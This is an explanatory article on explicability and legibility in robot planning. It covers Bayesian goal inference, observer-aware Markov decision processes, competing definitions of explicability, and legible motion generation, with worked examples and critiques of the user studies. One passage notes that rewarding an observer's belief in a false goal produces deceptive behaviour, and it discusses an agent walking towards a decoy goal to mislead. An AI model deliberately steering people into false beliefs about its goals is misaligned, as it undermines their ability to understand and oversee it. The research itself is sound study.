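# Explicability versus legibility: meeting an observer's expectations and conveying intent

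## Acting in front of an observer

Behaviour is explicable when it fits what an observer already believes about the agent, and legible when it lets the observer work out the agent's goal. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, here usually a robot or a program but sometimes a person. Researchers in robotics and automated planning study both properties because a machine can do its job efficiently and still leave the people around it unsure what it is doing.

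*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a standard example in which a self-driving car and a pedestrian are both approaching a crosswalk. To save time, the car can come in fast and brake late, but the pedestrian does not know that it will stop and may feel unsafe. A car that takes her point of view into account brakes earlier, which loses a little time but shows her that it plans to stop. This early braking is observer-aware behaviour, meaning behaviour that an agent chooses partly for what an observer will come to believe on seeing it. A human driver could convey the same message with a wave, but the research mostly concerns what an observer can infer from the driving alone.

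Whether early braking works depends on what the pedestrian thinks about the car. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish three models. The agent's true model covers its actual goals, abilities, action costs and situation. Here, the car has detected the pedestrian and is going to stop. The observer's model is what the pedestrian believes about these things, and it may be wrong, for example if she thinks the car has not noticed her. She may also be undecided and hold several models, each with some probability. The car cannot observe her model directly, so it plans with a third model, its own estimate of hers. Only the true model has to describe what the agent can really do, since a pedestrian may expect a car to stop within a distance that no brakes allow.

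In the usual set-up, the observer is passive. She watches and forms beliefs but does not help, hinder or answer the agent.

### How an observer reads behaviour

The account of how the observer forms those beliefs comes from psychology. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) separates two inferences. You infer a goal from an action when you see a friend busy with a kettle and a jar and conclude that she is making coffee. You infer an action from a goal when you know that she wants coffee and expect her to heat some water. Neither conclusion follows from the evidence alone, since someone who wants coffee could, for example, start by planting a coffee bush. Observers need a further assumption to rule out implausible actions and goals.

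Gergely and Csibra propose the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) states that a goal explains an action if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching that goal in the circumstances. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) comes closer to the wording engineers later used, stating that actions bring about goals "by the most efficient means available".

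The evidence comes from a study of one-year-olds that Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported in 1995 in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. Csibra and Gergely describe the same result at nine months. The infants watch a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, repeatedly, until they are used to it. Then the rectangle disappears. Infants now look longer if the circle keeps jumping than if it goes straight across, even though the jump is familiar and the straight line is new. Csibra and Gergely take the longer looking as a sign that the infants expected the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal. The result held when the experimenters removed cues, such as self-propulsion, that make a shape look alive. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) base their work with robot arms on the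 same principle and cite evidence that people apply it to robots.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning starts from a goal and works out good actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from the actions to the goal that would make sense of them, and the tool for running it is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

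The last term is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to the goal before watching the agent. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the agent had that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability she assigns to the goal after watching. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". She calculates the right-hand side for each goal she is considering, then divides by the total so the results add up to 1.

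The likelihood requires some theory of how agents act. If the observer assumed perfect rationality, a single clumsy step would rule out the true goal for good. Baker and colleagues use a more forgiving assumption, the noisy-rational observer model, under which she expects cheaper behaviour to be exponentially more likely than costlier behaviour:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a | θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′ | θ))

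Here s is the current state (the agent's position and surroundings), a is an action, and θ is the goal being considered. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that an agent with goal θ takes action a in state s. Q(s, a | θ) is the value of taking a and then pursuing θ as well as possible; in a maze with a penalty for every step, it is minus the total penalty still to come. The sum over all available actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how rational the observer assumes the agent to be. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows nearly all the probability goes to the best one. With β = 1, an action whose value is one unit below the best is about 0.37 (e⁻¹) times as likely as the best. Dragan and Srinivasa apply the same exponential to whole paths, arguing that an observer who expects the best path would not be completely surprised by one that differs slightly.

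The meaning of a β value depends on the units of cost. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) sets the temperature τ, which is 1/β, to 0.01. A move in its maze also costs 0.01, so an action that wastes one move is still about 0.37 times as likely as the best action, although such a low temperature looks like near-perfect rationality.

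One of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes gives a small example of the update. The agent is heading for goal A or goal B, and it can move in any of eight directions or stay put. With β = 1, the probability that it first heads south is about 0.08 if its goal is A and about 0.05 if its goal is B. Suppose the observer initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.5, then sees the agent head south.

- For A: 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.040
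- For B: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025
- Total: 0.065

Her new belief in A is 0.040 / 0.065, or about 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for B. These figures become her prior for the next move. If that move favoured A in the same proportion, her belief in A would rise to about 0.72. The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, 8 to 5, so likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.5 would have shifted her belief by the same amount. South is a poor move for either goal, less likely than if the agent had picked at random among its nine actions. But because A and B are the only hypotheses she considers, a strange action cannot lower her belief in both.

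Baker and colleagues tested how well this describes real people. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, pausing each animation part-way to ask how likely each goal was. The average judgments correlated at 0.97 with a version of the model in which the agent may change its goal on the way, and at 0.82 with a version in which the goal is fixed. But a crude rule that picks whichever goal the dot's last step was heading for correlated at 0.96, so most of the trials barely tested the theory.

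The most informative trials had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall and its latest step favoured neither A nor B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning predicted this preference, but the crude rule did not. This is decent evidence that people judge efficiency over the whole path, at least for dots in mazes when the experimenters have told them that the dots are pursuing goals.

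### The observer-aware Markov decision process

To plan around an observer's beliefs, an agent needs those beliefs inside its planning problem. The standard formal planning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, whose effects may be partly random, and collects rewards as it goes. Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP) puts an observer into it. An OAMDP consists of eight things:

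⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀, Θ, B, R⟩

- S is the set of states, and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts.
- A is the set of actions.
- T gives the transitions: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- Θ is the set of types. A type is a hypothesis about the agent, such as a possible goal, intention or capability.
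- B is the observer's belief function. It takes the history (every state and action so far) and returns a probability for each type.
- R is the reward. R(s, a, b) is what the agent earns for taking action a in state s while the observer holds belief b.

The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, B(hₜ)), where hₜ is the history up to time t. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the reward depends on b, so two agents in the same state can receive different rewards because they reached it by different routes, and the usual methods for solving MDPs no longer apply directly.

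B can in principle be any function of the history. The common choice is Bayes' rule with the noisy-rational likelihood, one step at a time:

bₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ T(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | θ) × π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × bₜ(θ)

The transition term cancels when it is the same for every type, as it did in the sum above, so it matters only when the same action would have different results for different types of agent.

Types in an OAMDP are fixed, so the planner's imagined observer is the fixed-goal version of Baker and colleagues' model, the version that matched people least well. In their second experiment, participants judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at earlier points. The fixed-goal model's correlation with these judgments fell to 0.57, against 0.95 for the version with changing goals. Many of its largest errors in the first experiment came from the mazes with a gap, where a path could point to one goal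 and then turn to another. People quickly changed their judgments after such a turn, while the fixed-goal model continued to give weight to the earlier movements. A planner that relies on this model may therefore overestimate how long an early hint will influence the observer once later movements point elsewhere.

The crosswalk needs only a small model of this kind. In Miura and Zilberstein's version, the state records the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position, and each action changes the speed by up to 2 units in either direction. The car's type is Aware or NotAware, depending on whether it has detected the pedestrian. Both types incur a penalty of 1 per time step at speeds between 2 and 3, and 5 at any other speed. A collision adds a penalty of 1,000, but a NotAware car does not take this into account. Only an Aware car therefore has a reason to accept the higher penalty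 for driving slowly, so braking is evidence of awareness. The policy that best conveys awareness brakes immediately and keeps braking until the car has stopped.

Lepers and colleagues use separate symbols for the agent's own reward R, which can depend on the observer's belief, and the reward that the observer attributes to each type of agent, which does not involve the observer. The pedestrian supposes that the car's reward depends on its speed and perhaps on collisions, but she does not suppose that it depends on what she thinks. As Lepers and colleagues note, the agent's behaviour will then probably not match any of her types perfectly.

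Changing only the reward R, with the world and the observer's way of reasoning held fixed, changes how the agent behaves. A reward that rises as the observer becomes more certain of the agent's true type produces legible behaviour. The car brakes at once, and the agent in the maze sets off south to make clear that it is not going to B. A penalty on her belief that the agent is acting at random, which requires adding a random type to Θ, produces explicable behaviour. The maze agent then simply makes progress towards its goal. Rewarding her belief in a false goal produces deception, and rewarding her uncertainty produces concealment. An agent rewarded only for her uncertainty could earn that reward by standing still, so the planner has to include some reward for the task.

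*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) writes that mixture as λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (belief reward), with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the belief reward has no weight, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. A lower λ lets the car accept a longer trip in order to reassure the pedestrian.

All this rests on the strong assumptions that the agent knows exactly how the observer updates her beliefs and that the observer sees every state and action, though Lepers and colleagues drop the assumption that she sees everything. The observer is also assumed to be passive. In the crosswalk model, the pedestrian steps forward with probability 0.9 at each time step, whatever the car does. Miura and Zilberstein admit that this is not strictly true of pedestrians, but defend it by arguing that the car has to adapt to the pedestrian and not the other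 way round.

The observer usually does not suspect, either, that the agent is planning for her benefit. She interprets its behaviour as if it did not know she was there, which Miura and Zilberstein call the keyhole setting. She therefore takes early braking to be what an Aware car would do anyway, although the car is braking early partly to influence what she believes. The assumption that she suspects nothing can fail outright when the agent is deceptive. Suppose an agent whose true goal is X walks towards Y to mislead her. If she knows that it is trying to manipulate her, she may conclude from the walk that its goal is X. An OAMDP can model such an observer because B may be any function of the history, but most established methods for turning behaviour into beliefs assume an observer who suspects nothing.

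## Explicability: behaviour the observer can account for

Planning researchers have defined explicability in four main ways since 2015. An example from *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field's terms, helps to compare them. A robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal, G. The observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight there. But the robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall on the straight path, so it takes a detour. The detour is the best plan in the robot's true model, but it puzzles the observer, who does not think the arm matters and so sees the detour as a waste of steps.

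### Labelling the actions

The earliest definition comes from Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. They wanted the robot to minimise

cost of its plan + α × distance between its plan and the plan the observer expects

where α sets how much the observer's expectations count. The trouble is that the robot does not know the observer's model, so it cannot work out what she expects. Zhang and colleagues replaced the distance with something people can report, namely what each action seems to be for. The observer attaches one or more task labels to each action, or leaves it blank if she cannot see the point of it. Explicability is then the share of actions with a label. The robot learns to predict the labels from examples, so it can score a new plan without asking anyone.

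Their example is a rover that has to put a box in a storage area and observe two marked locations. The available labels are COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. The rover drives to a box and loads it, and the observer labels both actions COLLECT. The storage area is now close by, so she expects STORE next. The rover drives somewhere else, but it could be on its way to one of the marked locations, so she labels the move OBSERVE. Then it drives straight back to where it was. She cannot explain this move, so she leaves it blank. Three of the four actions have labels, so the score is 0.75.

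The move labelled OBSERVE is awkward for this definition because it counts for as much as the moves the observer expected, even though she did not expect it. For this reason, Chakraborti and colleagues object that someone who can name a task for every action has not necessarily expected the plan.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the measure on 13 people, who watched videos of a robot building towers from blocks. Heavy and light blocks looked the same, but the heavy ones took more effort to lift, so the robot's least-effort plan sometimes included extra moves to avoid lifting one. Participants could label 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% in the plans chosen for explicability. They rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable plans 9.65. The gap is large, but the researchers picked test problems in which the least-effort plan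 was likely to look odd. They also offered only one label, "building tower", so participants were judging whether each action helped with the tower.

### Measuring the distance

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) returned to measuring a plan's distance from the plans the observer expects. They assume that someone can write down the observer's model, for example from the rules of a factory floor. The expected plans are the optimal plans in that model, and an explicable plan is one close to the nearest of them.

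This requires a way to measure how far apart two plans are, and they combine three. The simplest, action distance, compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and then switches on its indicator, while the observer expects the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so their action distance is 0, even though any driver would notice the difference. The other two measures can detect it. Causal-link distance compares which actions make which later actions possible, and state-sequence distance compares, step by step, the situations the plans pass through. A regression model then learns how the three distances relate to the scores people give.

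Kulkarni and colleagues collected training scores for the car from 20 licensed drivers, who marked each action as explicable or not. The distances accounted for about 90% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% in a similar exercise with a delivery robot. Ten people then scored the car's most explicable plans and its most efficient ones on 13 new problems. They gave the explicable plans higher scores on all 13, though those plans were less efficient on seven.

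It is less clear that the scores measure expectations. Kulkarni and colleagues built the observer's model partly from a questionnaire about what the car *should* do, and drivers can want a car to signal without expecting that it will. Similarly, the delivery robot's most efficient plan carries a drink and an electronic device on one tray, where the drink might spill, while its explicable plan makes separate trips. People may have marked the single trip down because they disliked the risk, rather than because they didn't expect it. Chakraborti and colleagues criticise both sets of experiments on these grounds. They also doubt that a model learned from a crowd fits any particular observer, and Kulkarni and colleagues did have to leave out two questions on which the drivers were divided.

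Scoring a plan by its share of explicable actions also causes a practical problem, because the score can rise or fall as the plan unfolds. For example, a car that turns into a parking space and parks is behaving as expected, but its score drops if it then switches on its indicator. A planner that always extends the best-looking partial plan can therefore miss the best complete one. Kulkarni and colleagues' search keeps looking for better solutions within a cost limit after it finds the first.

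### Solving the observer's version of the problem

A stricter definition uses no labels or learned distances. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, require an explicable plan to work in the robot's model and to have close to the lowest possible cost in the observer's model. In the all-or-nothing form of this definition, the plan must be one of the solutions to the problem as the observer understands it. For a partial plan, the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues requires that at least one way of finishing it solves both the agent's problem and the observer's. A more pessimistic version requires that every way of finishing it solves both.

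Whether a plan counts as a solution depends on how good a planner the observer is. The robot's detour is explicable if she accepts any route that reaches G, but not if she expects the shortest one. Most of the work assumes she expects the shortest, which makes the test clear but strict, since a detour of two steps fails just as a detour of forty does. The robot may also have no plan that passes. If the arm cannot get past the wall, the robot cannot take the only route the observer would accept. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore treat explicability as a matter of degree, with plans in the observer's set of solutions scoring highest.

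Both the distance and the membership definitions assume the observer has a single model of the agent. They measure how badly the agent's behaviour fits that model, but they leave out what the observer concludes from a bad fit.

### The unknown-agent hypothesis

The most recent definition fills that gap. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) let the observer hold several models, each with a probability. They add the unknown-agent hypothesis, M₀, that none of her models is right. The robot may have broken down, for instance, or it may have a goal that she has not thought of. Since she cannot say how such an agent would behave, M₀ gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. She normally starts by giving M₀ a lower probability than her other models.

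The explicability of a behaviour τ is then the probability she gives to all her other models together after seeing it:

E(τ) = 1 − P(M₀ | τ)

In the earlier maze example, heading south was a poor move for either goal (probability 0.08 for A and 0.05 for B), yet it could only shift the observer's belief from B to A because she had no other hypothesis. Under the added hypothesis M₀, the agent picks at random from nine actions, so it heads south with probability 1/9, or about 0.11. If M₀ has a prior of 0.1 and A and B have 0.45 each, the move raises the observer's probability for M₀ from 0.10 to 0.16, so its explicability E is 0.84. For a closed-world observer, who gives M₀ a probability of zero, E is 1 whatever the agent does, so the definition is only useful for an open-world observer, who gives M₀ a probability above zero.

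The 2021 version of *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, also scores behaviour while it is still going on. The agent is penalised at each step in proportion to the observer's current belief in M₀, and the designer can weight some steps more than others. The earlier definitions mostly scored whole plans, which corresponds to putting all the weight on the last step.

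To recover those definitions, suppose that the observer has just one model, M₁, besides M₀, and that she has seen the complete behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

E(τ) = P(τ | M₁) P(M₁) / [P(τ | M₁) P(M₁) + P(τ | M₀) P(M₀)]

If there are N possible behaviours, P(τ | M₀) is 1/N for all of them. The last term in the brackets is therefore a constant, and E(τ) goes up exactly when P(τ | M₁) does. Ranking behaviours by explicability is the same as ranking them by how likely they are in the observer's model. (Sreedharan and colleagues write that E is proportional to this likelihood. That is not quite right, because the likelihood also appears in the denominator, but the ranking is the same.) The rest depends on how she expects an agent to choose its plans:

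- If she expects a perfect planner, each of the m cheapest plans has probability 1/m and every other plan has probability 0. E then takes one value for the cheapest plans and 0 for the rest, which is the all-or-nothing definition.
- If she expects a noisy-rational agent, P(τ | M₁) is proportional to exp(−β(C(τ) − C*)), where C(τ) is the cost of the behaviour in her model and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan. E then falls as the extra cost grows, which is the distance definition with extra cost as the distance.

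A very high β gives the perfect planner again. At β = 0, the agent behaves just like M₀, and nothing it does can change the observer's mind.

The earlier work fits this account less closely than it appears to. Kulkarni and colleagues' study of the car used three plan distances, not extra cost. The account covers those distances only if the observer finds behaviour less likely the further it lies from an expected plan by those measures. Sreedharan and colleagues state this condition in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. Zhang and colleagues' labels fit only to the extent that the share of unlabelled actions is a fair substitute for distance.

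To illustrate how the score behaves, suppose the observer of the robot with the arm can see ten routes to G. The straight one takes 4 steps and the other nine take 6. Each step costs 1, β is 2, and M₀ has a prior of 0.1. In her model, the straight route has a probability of about 0.86 and each of the others about 0.016. Under M₀, each route has a probability of 0.1. If the robot goes straight, her confidence in her model rises from 0.90 to 0.99. If it takes a detour, her confidence falls to 0.59.

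### When better alternatives were available

Under the Bayesian definition, the explicability of a behaviour depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose four more routes to G open up, each taking 4 steps. The detour is still 2 steps longer than the shortest route, but its explicability drops from 0.59 to 0.31 because the robot has now passed up five better routes instead of one. A definition based only on distance gives the detour the same score in both cases. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that the drop makes intuitive sense, since an observer should be more surprised by an agent that ignores many good options.

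Extra bad options instead raise the score, which is harder to defend. Adding ten very long routes to the original ten increases the explicability of the detour from 0.59 to 0.74. The observer never expected the long routes, so her model does not change, but the random agent now spreads its probability over twenty routes instead of ten. The score therefore depends on how many behaviours the designer counts as possible, and people probably do not count very bad routes in this way.

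Sreedharan and colleagues tested the effect of better options in the first of three user studies in the 2020 preprint, recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, with the robot following a roundabout path on both. One map had more possible routes to the goal. Participants rated the robot's path on each map from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising) and described the path they would have expected. The researchers kept only the 22 of 34 responses that described a straight line, so that everyone was comparing the robot's path with the same expectation.

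The average surprise was 8.227 on the map with more routes and 7.591 on the other. The difference is in the predicted direction, and a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the extra routes had no effect (p = 0.04). The support is weak because the gap is about 0.6 points on a 0 to 10 scale, the filter removed a third of the responses, and the researchers also moved the start and the goal sideways between the maps. Showing the maps together may also have drawn attention to the extra routes, and an observer who sees one robot in one room has nothing to compare it with.

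### One explanation or several

Because E adds up the probabilities of all the observer's models except M₀, it makes no difference whether one model explains the behaviour or several do. Suppose she thinks that an office robot is fetching either coffee or mail, with a prior of 0.45 for each. One path has a probability of 0.2 under both goals. Another has a probability of 0.4 if the robot is fetching coffee and 0 if it is fetching mail. Either way, the total is 0.18:

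- Shared path: 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Coffee-only path: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.18

If both paths are equally likely under M₀, they are equally explicable, although the observer can tell what the robot is doing only from the coffee-only path. This also partly answers the objection about task labels. The observer could readily explain the rover's turn towards a marked location, even though she had not thought it the most likely move, and this makes the turn more explicable under the Bayesian definition.

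An explanation the observer finds unlikely can be good enough when the only alternative is M₀, the model in which the agent acts at random. Sreedharan and colleagues write that a behaviour possible only in a model with a low prior will not score highly, even if that model makes it very likely. This is too strong, because the score depends on how the model compares with M₀. Suppose a model and M₀ both have a prior of 0.01, and the behaviour has a probability of 0.5 in the model but only 0.001 under M₀. If the observer's other models rule the behaviour out, its explicability is above 0.99.

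The second user study tested whether it matters to people if a robot's behaviour has one possible explanation or several. Sreedharan and colleagues told participants that a robot was going to pick up coffee, pick up mail or do something the participants did not know about. One group saw it start on a path that could lead to either the coffee or the mail, and another saw it start on a path that could lead only to the coffee. The researchers calculated an explicability of about 0.99 for both paths. Participants rated their surprise on a 7-point scale. After the researchers excluded those who misread which goals were possible, the 32 people in the first group averaged 2.218 and the 31 in the second averaged 1.867 (p = 0.4).

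The preprint treats this as confirmation because it misreads the p-value of 0.4 as a high probability that there is no difference. The p-value means that, if there were no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 40% of such experiments. A study whose groups are too small to detect a real difference can easily produce the same result. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −0.5 to 1.2 points. The top of that range is a fifth of the scale, while the difference that counted as a success in the first study was only about a sixteenth of its scale. Both groups were also close to the "completely expected" end, which left little room for a difference to show.

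To show that people are indifferent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The study's results are compatible with both indifference and a moderate preference for a single clear explanation. In the 2021 paper, the researchers describe the studies as preliminary and call for further work.

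Neither study examined how people respond to watching the same agent repeatedly. An observer who has seen the robot go round the wall a few times may work out that its arm is in the way, and then the detour should no longer surprise her. Under the Bayesian definition, however, she can only become more confident in M₀ ("something I had not thought of"), because the definition has no mechanism for turning M₀ into a new model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that longer interactions may need such a mechanism.

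### Keeping explicable behaviour safe

In the arm example, a robot that optimized only for explicability would choose badly. It would take the straight route, which has a score of 0.99 but may drive the arm into the wall. The observer expects that route because she is wrong about the robot, and she can be wrong about a danger just as easily as about a route's efficiency. Taking the route she expects would also leave her mistake uncorrected. The robot could instead tell her about the arm, which would change her model rather than its route, but that takes time and a way to communicate.

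The early planners limited only a plan's cost. Kulkarni and colleagues' search discards any plan whose cost exceeds a set limit, however explicable the plan is. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) adds a safety limit, so the agent looks for behaviour the observer would expect only within a bound that the designer specifies. With a suitable bound, the robot would reject the straight route and look for the least surprising safe route.

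Other researchers have moved from planning to learning, where the agent has no complete model to plan with and improves its policy by trial and error. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) brought explicability into this setting. Safety is harder to guarantee there, since an agent that is still learning what people expect may try something dangerous. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) therefore aims to keep the risk low both during and after learning, and also limits how much task performance the agent may give up to meet expectations. Such limits prevent the worst outcomes of conforming to a mistaken observer, but the agent will still surprise her if every safe route looks strange to her.

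## Legibility: behaviour that reveals the goal

An explicable robot avoids surprising its observer, but she may still not know what it is trying to do. When the office robot takes a path that leads to both the coffee and the mail, nobody is surprised, but nobody can tell which one it is heading for. A legible robot would choose a path that makes this clear, preferably from the first few steps.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives the standard definition, that motion is legible if it lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". In a typical case, a robot and a person are clearing a table together. The robot reaches for one of the last two objects, and the sooner the person can tell which one, the sooner she can pick up the other.

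### From a path to a belief

To choose a legible movement, the robot has to estimate how probable each goal looks to the observer after she has seen part of it. Dragan and Srinivasa use this formula:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

- S is the start and Q is where the robot is now.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the path the observer has seen.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G.
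- V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to G.
- P(G) is the observer's prior for G.
- Z is the total over all the goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This is the noisy-rational observer model with β = 1, applied to whole paths. The observer gives every path to G a weight of exp(−cost), then computes the share of the weight that belongs to paths beginning with the movement she has seen. Summing over every possible path is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum using only its lowest-cost path. C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) is the cost of the lowest-cost path to G that begins with the observed movement, and V_G(S) is the cost of the lowest-cost path overall. The difference is the extra cost the robot has incurred if G is its goal. Each unit of extra cost makes G about 0.37 times as likely.

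Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for either a right-hand goal at (3, 4) or a left-hand goal at (−3, 4). Cost is distance travelled, and each goal is 5 units away. The observer gives each goal a prior of 0.5. The true goal is on the right. The robot could travel its first two units straight towards that goal, or go sideways to (2, 0) and then turn towards it.

| First two units | Waste if the goal is on the right | Waste if the goal is on the left | Probability of the right-hand goal | Length of whole route |
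|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 0 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 5 |
| Sideways to (2, 0) | 1.12 | 3.40 | 0.91 | 6.12 |

For the straight start, the two weights are e⁰ = 1 and e^(−1.84) = 0.16, so the probability of the robot's actual goal is 1 / 1.16 = 0.86. For the sideways start, the weights are 0.325 and 0.033, and the probability is 0.91. It is higher because going sideways is inefficient for both goals, but much more so for the one on the left. With a closed-world observer, the sideways start therefore raises the probability by 0.05 and adds 1.12 units of travel.

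### Scoring the whole path

A belief at one moment does not show how quickly the observer reached it. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The probability measures the observer's confidence, and the weight f(t) gives more credit for confidence gained early. The suggested weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the goal is usually obvious. Dividing by ∫ f(t) dt keeps the score between 0 and 1.

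If the robot in the example moves at a constant speed, the straight route scores about 0.77 and the route that starts sideways about 0.83. With equal weight on every moment, the scores would be 0.85 and 0.90. Giving earlier moments more weight widens the gap because the two routes differ most near the start. After 4 of the straight route's 5 units, the observer already assigns a probability of 0.99 to the robot's actual goal.

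The score can also be used to generate motion. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa start with the most efficient path, calculate how moving each point slightly would change the score, and shift the points to raise it. They repeat this many times, spreading each change along the path to keep it smooth. The method finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest score possible, so a different starting path can produce a different result.

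In a scene with two goals, the path bulges away from the goal the robot does not want. Animators call this exaggeration, one of their twelve classic principles, but in Dragan and Srinivasa's work it results from the optimisation rather than being programmed in. In the example, for each unit the robot travels straight towards the right-hand goal, it initially gets 1 unit closer to that goal and 0.28 units closer to the other, a difference of 0.72. If it goes sideways instead, it gets 0.6 units closer to the right-hand goal and 0.6 units further from the left-hand one, a difference of 1.2. The observer's belief depends only on this difference. Forward movement brings both goals closer by the same amount and so does not change her belief, which is why an optimiser replaces it with sideways movement. The score itself does not limit how far the exaggeration goes.

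A designer may not always want the most legible motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a model that generates motion with an adjustable level of legibility, from ambiguous to as clear as possible. At the clearest setting, it matched the best existing methods on reaching tasks, though all the tests were in simulation.

### What makes a goal hard to convey

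Exaggeration helps most when the goals are close together. If the two goals in the example are moved to (1.4, 4.8) and (−1.4, 4.8), still 5 units from the start, moving two units straight towards the right-hand goal raises the observer's probability for that goal only to 0.62, while moving two units sideways raises it to 0.74. The advantage of going sideways has grown from 0.05 to 0.12, but the detour has also grown, making the whole route 6.84 units long.

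The goal is also harder to infer in a smaller scene. If every distance in the original example is halved, the straight start gives 0.71 and the sideways start 0.76. A wrong turn in a small space wastes little, so it is weak evidence about the goal, and Dragan and Srinivasa find that the robot has to exaggerate more to compensate. The effect depends on the observer judging waste in absolute terms. If she judged it as a share of the trip, the size of the scene would make no difference.

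With more than two goals, moving away from one can mean moving towards another. If we add a third goal at (0, 5), between the other two, and make it the true one, its probability is only 0.48 after the robot moves two units straight ahead. After two units to the right it would be 0.20, with most of the rest on the right-hand goal. As Dragan and Srinivasa point out, the most legible path to a middle goal is therefore the direct one, and the robot may be unable to make its intent clear early on.

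The observer expects the robot to keep a safe distance from obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's scenes, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than she would expect, because passing on that side distinguishes between the two goals. In the optimisation, the lost clearance is one penalty among others.

### From paths to tasks

Many goals are not places. A robot stacking lettered blocks to spell a word can't show which word it intends by moving towards it, but its choice of first action can help reveal the word.

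In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to tasks like this, calling it transparent planning. The planner contains a model of the observer that turns a sequence of actions into a probability for each goal. It compares those probabilities with a target belief that assigns 1 to the true goal and 0 to the others, and its reward is minus the distance between the two. The best plan has the highest average reward per action. The true goal counts as conveyed when its probability exceeds that of the next most likely goal by at least 1 divided by the number of goals. With two goals, its probability must reach 0.75.

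In an example from MacNally and colleagues, the robot has to spell BASH, but the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The efficient first step for both words is to move H to the table, which doesn't show which word the robot is spelling. The robot picks up S instead and builds ASH on top of the B. This makes its goal clear, although the B is in the wrong place and the robot will have to take the stack apart to finish. If the observer is still unsure, the robot can take the A off and put it back on. MacNally and colleagues do not require the plan to make progress towards the goal while conveying it, and suggest switching to an ordinary planner afterwards.

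An experiment compared the transparent planner with an ordinary one on nine kinds of problem, using three simulated observers. A strict observer rules out any goal for which the actions are not optimal. A more forgiving one compares the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with that of the cheapest plan that does not. The third looks for landmarks, which are steps that every plan for a goal has to include. The transparent planner needed on average 37–83% as many actions as the ordinary planner to convey its goal to the strict observer, and 44–85% as many for the forgiving one. For the landmark observer, it needed about as many actions as the ordinary planner on five kinds of problem and 34–92% more on the other four.

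The planner assumed a forgiving observer in every case. While it repeated informative actions to help that observer, it delayed the landmarks that the third observer was looking for. So a plan can be highly legible to one observer and less legible than ordinary behaviour to another who reasons differently. MacNally and colleagues did not test which of the three observers is most like a person.

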